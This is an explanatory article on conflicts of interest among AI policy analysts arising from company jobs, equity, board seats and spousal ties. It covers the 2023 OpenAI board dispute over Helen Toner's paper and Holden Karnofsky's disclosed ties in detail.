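# Conflicts of Interest Among AI Policy Analysts: Company Jobs, Shares and Board Seats

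## What a conflict of interest is, and the three ties that create one

AI policy analysts research and recommend public policy on artificial intelligence. They work at think tanks, universities, nonprofits and companies, or advise governments. They write about whether developers of the most capable AI systems should need a licence, what tests those systems should pass before release, and who should pay when one causes harm. Some analysts work, or have worked, for the companies that such rules would bind. Some own shares in those companies or have a spouse who does, and a few help govern them.

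Any of these ties can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money or loyalty, could distort a judgement that ought to serve another purpose. The conflict exists even if the judgement is never distorted, so having one is not an offence, and careful, honest analysts have them. People disagree about whether it is enough for the analyst to tell readers, or whether the analyst should sell the shares, leave the board or avoid the subject.

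### Primary and secondary interests

The standard account comes from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson. As he restated it in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2004), a conflict exists when conditions tend to give a secondary interest undue influence over professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, which is the patient's health for a doctor and accurate advice that serves the public for a policy analyst.

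Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Thompson stresses that they are usually legitimate in themselves, and there is nothing wrong with earning a salary from an AI company. They become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional judgement. In 2009, a US Institute of Medicine committee built on this account in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which explains that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and compare than friendship or ambition, not because it corrupts more.

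Having a stake in a topic, or strong views about it, is not in itself a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* distinguishes conflicts from the training, experience and personal curiosity that come with any research career. An analyst who has believed for ten years that AI threatens human survival may reason badly because of that belief, but it does not compete with the job the way a shareholding does.

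In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, the legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects to Thompson's wording, arguing that the concept already had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* quotes the strict US legal definition, an incompatibility between someone's private interests and their "public or fiduciary duties". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards an organisation or purpose. A think-tank writer ordinarily owes readers no such duty, so a writer with a fortune in AI shares might have no conflict under the strict legal test. Thompson's broader test is more useful for this subject because it would include that writer.

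### Bias, misconduct and appearances

A conflict of interest may lead to bias, but it exists whether or not the analyst gives way to it, so saying that she has one describes her situation without judging her character. The National Academies committee treats bending a conclusion for gain as a different kind of offence, such as misconduct, that calls for different procedures. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* adds that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased people do not know that their behaviour has changed. An analyst's sincere belief that she is unaffected is therefore weak evidence that she is.

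Some policies also require professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. The committee thought this wording was a mistake. It implies that a real conflict begins only when someone yields to temptation, and it invites accusations from people who know little about the case. For example, a hostile reporter may suspect an analyst who happens to share a surname with an AI executive, even though the analyst has no conflict.

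Analysts with ties naturally reply that people should judge their arguments rather than their shares, but the committee answers that many of the people who rely on a judgement cannot assess it. Those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. The analysts' reply has some force in policy work, where they often state their premises for anyone to check. But legislators have to vote on a licensing rule before they can see whether a five-year forecast of its effect on the industry was right.

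Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee judges severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to a typical income in the profession, when the relationship is long or close, and when the professional has more discretion. Policy analysts have a great deal of discretion because no protocol fixes which costs to count or which scenarios to take seriously. Rules that ignore severity can exclude people over minor conflicts. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* describes an education economist whom officials barred from work on federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of other Americans, had student debt.

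### Why so many come from the companies

The field is young, and people enter it from many backgrounds. Yvette Bourcicot, one of the *2026 AI Policy Fellows* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had been a senior US Army official and had worked at Facebook, Airbnb and Match Group. Miles Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, part of that time as head of policy research, before leaving to work on policy from a nonprofit. Dean Ball moved from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to a new policy team at OpenAI in July 2026.

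Access to information is a large part of the attraction of a job at an AI company. In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that his ideas about how AI companies should govern themselves would stay "hopelessly abstract" if he remained outside one. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage accepted that he would lose some knowledge of the state of the art by leaving, though he thought plenty of information was public.

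Company affiliations are also common in the technical research that policy analysts draw on. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found at least one industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of them, rising to more than a third in 2024. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched over ten thousand papers from three leading conferences and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of them.

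### A company job

Brundage described the first mechanism from experience. It is hard, he wrote, to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and although he had tried, he was sure "there has been some bias". This is one man's account of a decision he had already made, but few people volunteer that kind of thing about their own work. The friendships do not end with the job. A former employee who criticises a company's safety testing may be criticising the people who came to her wedding. (A bad exit can leave a grudge instead, which distorts in the other direction.)

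Confidentiality limits what an analyst can write even when her judgement is sound. Ball secured a promise that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter in advance, and he kept his fellowship, as the Foundation for American Innovation confirmed in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He still warned readers that he might be unable to discuss lawsuits involving OpenAI, or its unreleased products. Confidentiality terms commonly outlast employment, so someone who left a company last year may know of a failed test that would settle a policy argument but be barred from mentioning it.

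Analysts who have left an AI company may also hope to return. *What are conflicts of interest and what can be done about them?*, by the Harvard political scientist Archon Fung, lists future employment among the common secondary interests of public officials. This applies just as well to analysts, including those who have never worked at an AI company but would like to. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against moves between government and industry, counted 14 former Biden administration officials at Anthropic. Companies can also support people after they leave. OpenAI offered Brundage's planned nonprofit funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. When he announced his departure, he had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or seem to.

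### Equity

Equity means shares, or options and stock units whose value depends on the share price. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which employees come to own gradually through a process called vesting. An employee who leaves before a grant vests usually forfeits it, so she has a reason to stay and to remain on good terms with the company. Once the grant vests, she keeps it when she moves to another job, which may be at a think tank.

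Shares in a private company are harder to sell because they have no public market, and holders depend mostly on sales that the company itself arranges. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The previous such sale had been ten months earlier, so a former employee who wants to end the conflict by selling may have to wait months. A stock-market listing would let holders sell on the open market, but Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that OpenAI's listing has been delayed.

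Anthropic listed in November 2026, but not all shareholders could sell immediately. Its filing set the earliest dates for reselling restricted shares, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), and insiders still had billions of shares locked up after trading began. Some people also keep their shares by choice. In a sale earlier that year, Anthropic staff sold less than the $5–6 billion in shares that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. One possible reason, according to 金融界, is that employees expected a better price after the listing.

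While analysts hold equity in a company, their wealth moves with its prospects, which depend partly on policy. A liability law, a licensing scheme or a ban on some product changes the profits that investors expect, so an analyst with equity has her own savings at stake when she recommends for or against such a measure.

### A governing role

A company's directors owe it a fiduciary duty. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that stockholders in an ordinary corporation elect directors, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in stock, all of which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors also weigh the public interest. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who hold no Anthropic equity, can elect some of its directors.

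Several trustees have run institutions that publish AI policy research. The first group included Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation. Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, joined later, and Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of them gained a financial stake by joining, so joining did not create the conflict that comes with equity. But trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests against its public purpose, and a trustee who publicly calls the company reckless is also judging the trust's own work.

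A seat on a company's governing body can create a conflict of interest for an analyst even if both roles serve the public. The National Academies committee uses a separate term, conflict of obligation, for a clash between two duties that each have a fair claim to come first. But when an analyst publishes under a think tank's name, readers are entitled to assume that her duty to them comes first, so her loyalty to the company's governing body is a secondary interest like any other. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher, ran into this problem when she sat on OpenAI's board and co-wrote a paper that criticised the company.

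Confidential information is a bigger problem in a governing role than in most jobs. Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, and directors generally see plans long before the public does. A governing role can also lead to a job. Cuéllar, who had by then stepped down from Carnegie, left the trust later in 2026 to become Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer. Even if he did not have the post in mind as a trustee, his move shows that someone with no financial stake in a company can later gain one.

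### Ties through a spouse

An analyst can have most of these conflicts through a spouse. A spouse's shares are part of the household's wealth, and the analyst may know the spouse's colleagues socially. *Disclosure, transparency, and accountability*, a survey of policies for public medicines committees in South-East Asia, found that the few formal definitions of a conflict of interest generally covered the jobs and financial interests of members' close relations as well as the members' own. Family ties are harder to spot because they do not appear on the analyst's CV, and harder to end because the shares or the job belong to someone else.

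### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure means telling readers or an employer about a tie, but it doesn't remove the tie. At best, it lets readers discount what they read, though they may discount it too much or too little.

Recusal means staying out of a particular piece of work or decision because of a tie. It can deal with a job, a shareholding, a board seat or a spouse's tie, but only if the affected work can be separated cleanly from the rest, and often it can't. Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and was one of Anthropic's first trustees. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the foundation stated that in his government role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The breadth makes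 sense, since a poor result for a rival could help OpenAI, but the government loses his help with evaluations, which had been a large part of his work there. Recusal on those terms would leave little to write about for a think-tank analyst whose whole subject is the regulation of three or four companies.

Divestment means selling or giving away the equity that creates the conflict. It ends the equity tie, including a spouse's if the spouse agrees to divest, but it doesn't remove friendships, knowledge of secrets or hopes of a job. It is possible only if the holder is free to transfer the shares. Fung mentions the blind trust, a common alternative for politicians, in which the owner does not know the particular holdings. A blind trust does little while its main asset is a block of one company's shares that nobody may yet sell. Only resignation ends a governing role, and a former director still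 knows what she learned in it.

### How large the pull can be

Take an illustrative case, with invented figures. An analyst earns $150,000 a year and holds $3 million in shares of one AI company. Legislators propose a rule that has a 10% chance of cutting the share price by 30%. If that happens she loses $900,000, or six years' salary. Her expected loss is

0.10 × 0.30 × $3,000,000 = $90,000,

which is 60% of a year's salary. A fall of that size is not far-fetched. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed that Friday at $88.30, about a fifth lower, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

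The $90,000 is what she would gain, on average, if the threat disappeared altogether, which no single paper is likely to achieve. If her paper lowered the chance of the price fall from 10% to 9%, her expected gain would be $9,000, and most papers surely do less. So she would expect to gain much less than $90,000 by shading one conclusion. That is only partly reassuring, because the money could influence her without her calculating anything. The National Academies committee points to research in which even small gifts swayed decisions without the recipients noticing, and she has six years' pay at stake.

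Whether her shares give her a reason to support or oppose a rule depends on how the rule would affect the company's value. Suppose that complying would cost her company 10% of its value, but that customers leaving weaker competitors because of the rule would add 25%. The share price would rise by 15%. With the same 10% chance, her expected gain is $45,000, and she has a financial reason to support the rule. A reader who knows only that she owns the shares can't tell whether she would gain or lose. The reader also needs a forecast of the rule's effect on the company and its rivals, which is often what the analyst is writing.

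## The OpenAI board member whose research paper criticised OpenAI

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, held no shares in OpenAI but had an unpaid seat on the nonprofit board that controlled it. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her and, by her account, lied to other directors to try to remove her. The board dismissed him on 17 November, but five days later he had his job back and Toner was leaving the board.

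Early press coverage gave the paper a large part in Altman's removal, but according to sworn evidence that has come out since, its part was much smaller. The dispute still matters here because Toner had obligations to both OpenAI's board and the readers of her research, and with this paper those obligations conflicted.

### A think-tank researcher joins the board

In January 2019, Toner became director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises US policymakers. Her former employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, had funded the centre's launch with a grant, and critics later faulted the centre for that funding. In 2021 she took over the OpenAI board seat of Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders.

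OpenAI (2021) announced that it had appointed her because of her CSET post and her knowledge of AI policy. It also mentioned approvingly a CSET paper she had co-written, which called for new ways of testing AI models and more sharing of information about AI accidents. Altman praised her emphasis on safety. So OpenAI knew it was recruiting someone who published on how AI developers should behave, and presented this as an advantage.

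OpenAI's board was unusual because its directors had to serve a nonprofit's mission instead of investors. The nonprofit owned and controlled the company that sold OpenAI's products. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI even stated in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity.

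By the autumn of 2023, several resignations had left the board with six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

### "Decoding Intentions"

Toner wrote "Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals" with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They asked how policymakers can tell whether a government or a company means what it says about AI. A promise tells the listener very little if the sender can break it without consequence, so their answer relied on costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender fails to follow through.

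"Decoding Intentions" described four ways of attaching a cost to a signal. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, so that customers or its own board can punish it for backing down. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by investing heavily in testing. It can take on installment costs, which fall due in the future, such as the yearly expense of verifying compliance. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can partly recover later, as a developer might after investing in models that are easier to interpret.

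They then applied the idea to military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies' release of large language models. The trouble came from the third case study, which compared OpenAI with Anthropic.

OpenAI's signal was the system card for its GPT-4 model, a document about the model's risks that the company published at launch. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that researchers interested in those risks had received it well, but that it had done less to convince anyone of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They wrote that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. In OpenAI's partial defence, they noted that ChatGPT ran on an older model already in wide use, which was "presumably" why the company had seen no need for such detailed safety testing.

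The release had nonetheless alarmed other big technology companies. Competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" to get products out faster. The authors found this strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also listed complaints about copyright, the working conditions of people who label training data, and "jailbreaks", tricks for getting past a model's safety controls.

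The paper was more favourable to Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. It interpreted the delay as a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off, and counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. It also said that Anthropic had wanted to promote industry norms, not to recoup the money through a larger market share.

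This claim about motive is the weakest part of the comparison. Costly signals are useful because outsiders can't observe motives, and a company might also delay a product because it is unfinished or expensive to run. The rest of the comparison is restrained. The complaints about OpenAI were already public, and the paper was mostly about something else. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director at the time, told Axios that the paper's authors had been looking primarily at governments. He said some of the corporate examples had gone well, but about others "we're not sure".

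### Altman's objection and the effort to remove her

In an email that The New York Times obtained and Futurism summarised, Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner because the paper endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company's handling of data. He did not think he and Toner agreed about the damage. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner defended the paper as academic work on the difficulty of judging what countries and companies intend to do with AI.

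Altman's complaint has some merit. A regulator, or a lawyer suing OpenAI, could make more use of a statement about corner-cutting from a sitting director than from an outsider. But he offered no evidence in the quoted parts of the email that anyone at the Commission had read the paper. It was a fairly obscure think-tank report until the board crisis made it famous.

Toner made her more serious charge in a podcast interview in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that after the paper came out, Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board. In the quoted remarks, she does not say what the alleged lies were. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

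Other evidence supports part of the charge. Sutskever later confirmed under oath that he had discussed Toner's possible removal with Altman and had supported it at least at one point. So there was an effort to remove her, but his testimony does not establish that Altman lied during it. During the negotiations over his return, Altman offered to apologise for how he had treated Toner over the paper, according to unnamed people cited in Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*.

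Toner's seat mattered because the board was so small. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove a colleague without warning or a formal meeting. With six directors, a majority was four, so Altman and Brockman needed two allies to win a vote. If Toner left, they would need only one, including for a vote to appoint new directors. Altman may not have been thinking about this, but directors who already distrusted him could see that her removal would make votes easier for him to win.

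### The dismissal and Altman's return

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever cast the four votes to dismiss Altman. They said in a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave almost no details.

Murdick pointed out to Axios that Altman had often told governments they could take comfort from the board's power to fire him. In the terms of "Decoding Intentions", he was tying his own hands. The directors used that power but could not make the dismissal last. Within three days, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs.

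OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. She later said the directors had all worked hard to keep the company succeeding. She also said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

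Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats under the deal, while D'Angelo kept his. The technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers joined the board.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and the board adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because a board may be entitled to dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to. The old directors had claimed only that they no longer trusted him.

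In May 2024, former directors Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance at AI companies "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Current directors Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine that they did not accept the pair's account of events, citing the review.

In her interview that month, Toner gave examples of what the board had not been told, including one about a conflict of interest. She said Altman had not informed the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Online critics said she was wrong about this. Marcus responded in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Altman had told the US Senate under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman's testimony supports her account of how he described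 himself, but it doesn't show what he told the board about the fund.

### Evidence given under oath

Much of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Lawyers questioned Sutskever in a deposition on 1 October 2025, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

When asked about Toner's paper, Sutskever said he had found it a strange thing for her to do, and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He did not recall what the paper's criticism of OpenAI was, but he remembered its praise for Anthropic.

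Sutskever had an even lower opinion of Altman's conduct. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and confirmed that he had been considering action against Altman for at least that long before the vote.

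The memo had weaknesses. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He blamed the board's inexperience for a rushed process. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters (2026) reported that Murati later testified on one point herself, saying that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's safety board.

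Jurors saw Toner's testimony on video. According to Fortune (2026), she said the events leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and the directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior". Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, recorded her saying that the pattern included problems with honesty and candour and that no single action had led to the dismissal. She also testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Atkins (2026) described another recording, in which a former director who had voted for the dismissal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying".

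Sworn testimony can still be biased. Musk's lawyers used these witnesses to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted, and Altman answered that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Sutskever also had a conflict of interest, because he still held a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His evidence against Altman is more believable because it went against those interests, but that reason doesn't apply to what he told OpenAI's lawyer about Toner and Anthropic.

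Sutskever testified that, over the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. A call with Anthropic's leaders followed, and Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever recalled them expressing "excitement" at first. Anthropic then raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever opposed the idea. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the directors, but he could not remember for certain whether anyone had advocated a merger.

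OpenAI's lawyer raised the merger soon after asking about the paper and about Toner's past connection with Open Philanthropy, implying that she had favoured Anthropic all along. But a board that has just dismissed its chief executive needs someone to run the company, so the options Toner would consider in that emergency are poor evidence of what she was thinking when she wrote about Claude. If she thought highly of Anthropic's leaders, that was an opinion, not a conflict of interest, and Sutskever's testimony doesn't suggest that she stood to gain from Anthropic's success.

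### How far the paper was a cause

Sutskever had been thinking of removing Altman since at least the autumn of 2022, well before the paper existed, and the complaints in his memo were about how Altman treated executives. Both facts count against Futurism's suggestion in November 2023 that Altman's quarrel with Toner was the main cause of his dismissal.

Sutskever and Toner both have some reason to prefer a story about a long pattern of dishonesty, because neither would want to have fired a chief executive over a personal slight. But Sutskever disliked the paper and had supported removing Toner, so he had little reason to protect her, which makes his evidence on this point the best available.

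The quarrel probably contributed less to the firing. Toner said in 2024 that Altman's behaviour after publication further damaged the directors' ability to trust him, when they were already talking "pretty seriously" about firing him. The quarrel may also have hurried them because they risked losing one of their votes on the board, though this is an inference from how the votes were divided. Without the paper, the directors would still have had the memo, and Sutskever would still have been urging them to act, so Altman would probably have lost his job anyway, though perhaps not that week.

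### Did her duty as a director forbid the paper?

Altman complained that Toner's research had made her a bad director. In his view, her loyalty to CSET competed with her loyalty to OpenAI. People usually worry instead that a board seat will make an analyst too kind to the company.

At an ordinary company, Altman would have had a good case. Toner could question him at board meetings and, with three other directors, dismiss him, so she had less need than outside researchers to criticise OpenAI in print. Sutskever also thought the paper was improper, and his view carries some weight because by then he wanted Altman gone.

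But OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, had to protect a mission, and harm to the business did not automatically harm that mission. The company's charter warned against a competitive race that left too little time for safety precautions. Toner and her co-authors wrote that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged such a race. A director who argues this in public may be serving the mission even if she embarrasses the company. The paper's criticisms also did not depend on confidential information, since they concerned publicly known products and controversies.

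A duty to humanity is so broad that a director could use it to justify almost anything, including the company's destruction. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that it "definitely" would not have done so in November 2023. A nonprofit needs money, staff and a tolerable relationship with regulators to do any good, so its directors have to care about those things too.

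Advising a director to raise her concerns privately makes less sense when management decides how much she knows. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being very informed". The problem may have continued after she left. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks OpenAI's compliance with the agreements behind its later restructuring, found early signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the company as those agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access to do so.

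On balance, loyalty to OpenAI's mission allowed Toner to criticise the company in public, but it also meant her colleagues could fairly expect advance notice.

### Would notice, recusal or disclosure have helped?

Advance notice would have been the easiest remedy. Toner could have sent the board the final text a week before publication, too late for changes but early enough for OpenAI's lawyers to prepare for questions. A chief executive who sees a paper before publication might ask for edits, and an author who sits on his board may find it hard to refuse. A ban on company edits, like the one protecting Dean Ball's newsletter, would make that less likely. But notice would not have satisfied Altman if he really meant that any amount of criticism from a director was damaging.

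Recusal would have prevented this quarrel. Imbrie and Daniels could have written the company case study without Toner, or the three of them could have left it out. But Toner would have had to stay out of all work comparing AI developers, not just avoid writing about OpenAI, because what Sutskever remembered was the praise for Anthropic. The board would still have faced the complaints about Altman's honesty.

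The parties could also have settled the terms at the start. OpenAI praised Toner's research when it announced her appointment in 2021, but didn't explain what would happen if she wrote about OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's recusals along with his appointment. They cover his government work, so they are no model for someone who publishes under her own name, but his terms were public from the start. A sentence in 2021 confirming that Toner could still publish criticism, with a few days' notice, would have forced OpenAI to accept this or choose someone else.

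Fuller disclosure would not have addressed Altman's objection that a director's criticism carries extra weight, because the more prominently a paper mentions its author's board seat, the more weight the criticism carries. Disclosure does help readers, by telling them that the author has a duty to one of the companies discussed and may know things she can't print.

Even a complete description of Toner's tie to OpenAI would not have told readers how she was getting on with the chief executive. By her account, the directors were seriously discussing his dismissal at about the time of the quarrel over the paper. The paper was presumably written before most of those talks, but anyone reading its comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn would have wanted to know about them. Toner could not have disclosed them without exposing the board's private deliberations.

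### Did the seat change the research?

CSET describes its work as independent. Its director, Murdick, told Axios that the centre provides unbiased, nonpartisan information, does not begin research with an ideology, and has an incentive to help people who face difficult decisions. He said he knew nothing about what had happened in OpenAI's governance. Murdick was vouching for his own institution, and in the published interview Axios did not ask, and he did not explain, how CSET handled an author who helped to govern a company she was writing about. He also said he was concerned that people who wanted to maximise profit from AI products now had an edge, which put him closer to one side of the OpenAI dispute than to the other. Toner later became CSET's executive director, so the centre evidently did not hold the affair against her.

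The board seat may have made the paper harsher on OpenAI. A director who was losing faith in Altman might have judged his company more severely, and the authors gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt about its motives. But they also gave OpenAI some benefit of the doubt about the testing of ChatGPT. Two of the three authors had no seat on OpenAI's board and made the same criticisms, and an unaffiliated researcher could easily have written every sentence in that passage.

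The seat did not obviously make the paper softer either, and it matters here that Toner was unpaid and had no equity to lose. Many OpenAI employees had more at stake. Until 2024 the company's exit agreements included a clause against disparaging it, and former staff who broke the clause risked losing their vested equity, as Hetzner recounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his equity to stay free to speak. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the provision should never have been in its documents.

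The board seat most likely affected what the paper left out. The paper was about whether outsiders can trust AI companies' commitments, and a board that can discipline the chief executive is supposed to help make those commitments credible. Toner knew that OpenAI's board had not heard about ChatGPT in advance. That would have been more useful to a policymaker deciding how far to rely on company boards than the complaints about copyright and jailbreaks. She could hardly publish it as a sitting director, and the passage on ChatGPT's release contains only an outsider's guess about why OpenAI had not done more testing.

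## The case for keeping tied analysts who disclose

Some people in AI policy think an analyst with a company tie should state it plainly and keep working. They accept that the tie could bias her, but they expect policy to be worse without people like her, because much of the relevant knowledge is held within a few companies. They also think readers who know about the tie can judge her arguments on their merits.

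The clearest statements of this view come from people explaining their own ties, so the statements call for some care. But dismissing the view only because the people defending it have ties would mean assuming it is wrong.

### Why the best-informed people have ties

A developer knows what its new model can do before outsiders do, and it can see how customers use its products on a scale no survey could match. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) used this access to justify doing policy research in-house. It had long argued that good safety research needs close contact with the most advanced systems, and it applied "the same logic" to research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society. Its staff could already see software engineering jobs changing, new threats emerging from the company's own systems, and early signs of AI speeding up AI research.

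A rule might require companies to report when AI systems start doing a large share of their research. The legislator writing it has to choose what to measure and set a threshold. Someone who has watched this change from inside a company can warn that the measure is easy to game, or that every large developer passed the threshold last year. An outsider might work this out too, but perhaps only after the rule had failed.

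Excluding tied analysts would also not stop AI companies from giving advice themselves. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy whose wife is Anthropic's president, expected much of the advice on AI safety standards to come from AI company employees when he was first considering work in the area. He argued that their conflict was more direct than his, but that it could not be a reason to shut them out of the relevant conversations. Lobbyists will talk to legislators whatever think tanks decide. A think tank that turns away every tied analyst loses people who know enough to contradict the lobbyists, and some of those people will presumably take jobs at the companies instead.

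That leaves the risk of bias, which defenders of this view expect readers to handle. An analyst has to give reasons, and a reader who knows about her shares knows which reasons to check. If she claims that a testing rule would delay new models by six months, he can ask where the figure came from and see what people without shares make of it. (Whether readers really do this is something psychologists have tested.)

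Readers can check a tied analyst's claims about public facts much more easily than claims based on her inside knowledge, but that knowledge was the reason for keeping her. If she writes that an unreleased model's safeguards held up in testing, no reader can confirm it, and her confidentiality terms may stop her from giving details. Her advice therefore becomes harder to judge on its merits as more of it depends on what only she has seen.

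Defenders can answer that much of an analyst's expertise isn't secret. Someone who has worked at a developer knows which tests are hard to run and which promises its engineers would find absurd, and she can use that knowledge to assess public evidence. This is probably the best version of the expertise argument. But she would still have the knowledge if she sold her shares. The argument is therefore a strong reason to keep these analysts, a weaker reason to let them keep their company roles, and hardly any reason to let them keep their shares.

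### Holden Karnofsky's ties to two companies

Karnofsky is a hard test case because few ties are closer than his, and he was open about them. He joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of a deal in which Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and he stayed until 2021. He already had personal connections to the field's leaders before he joined. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that he was once roommates with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. He and Dario's sister Daniela also lived with Dario while they were engaged.

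OpenAI made both siblings vice-presidents after Karnofsky joined its board. They left in late 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues, and Daniela Amodei became its president. She kept equity in OpenAI, so Karnofsky had a financial interest in two rival companies through his wife.

Before he took a formal policy role, readers of his blog asked how he planned to deal with his conflict of interest. He told them that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding, and that she hadn't pledged any of her OpenAI equity. She might pledge more if there were a compelling reason. He often mentioned the conflict at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it. He thought he might conclude that he couldn't work on AI standards at all.

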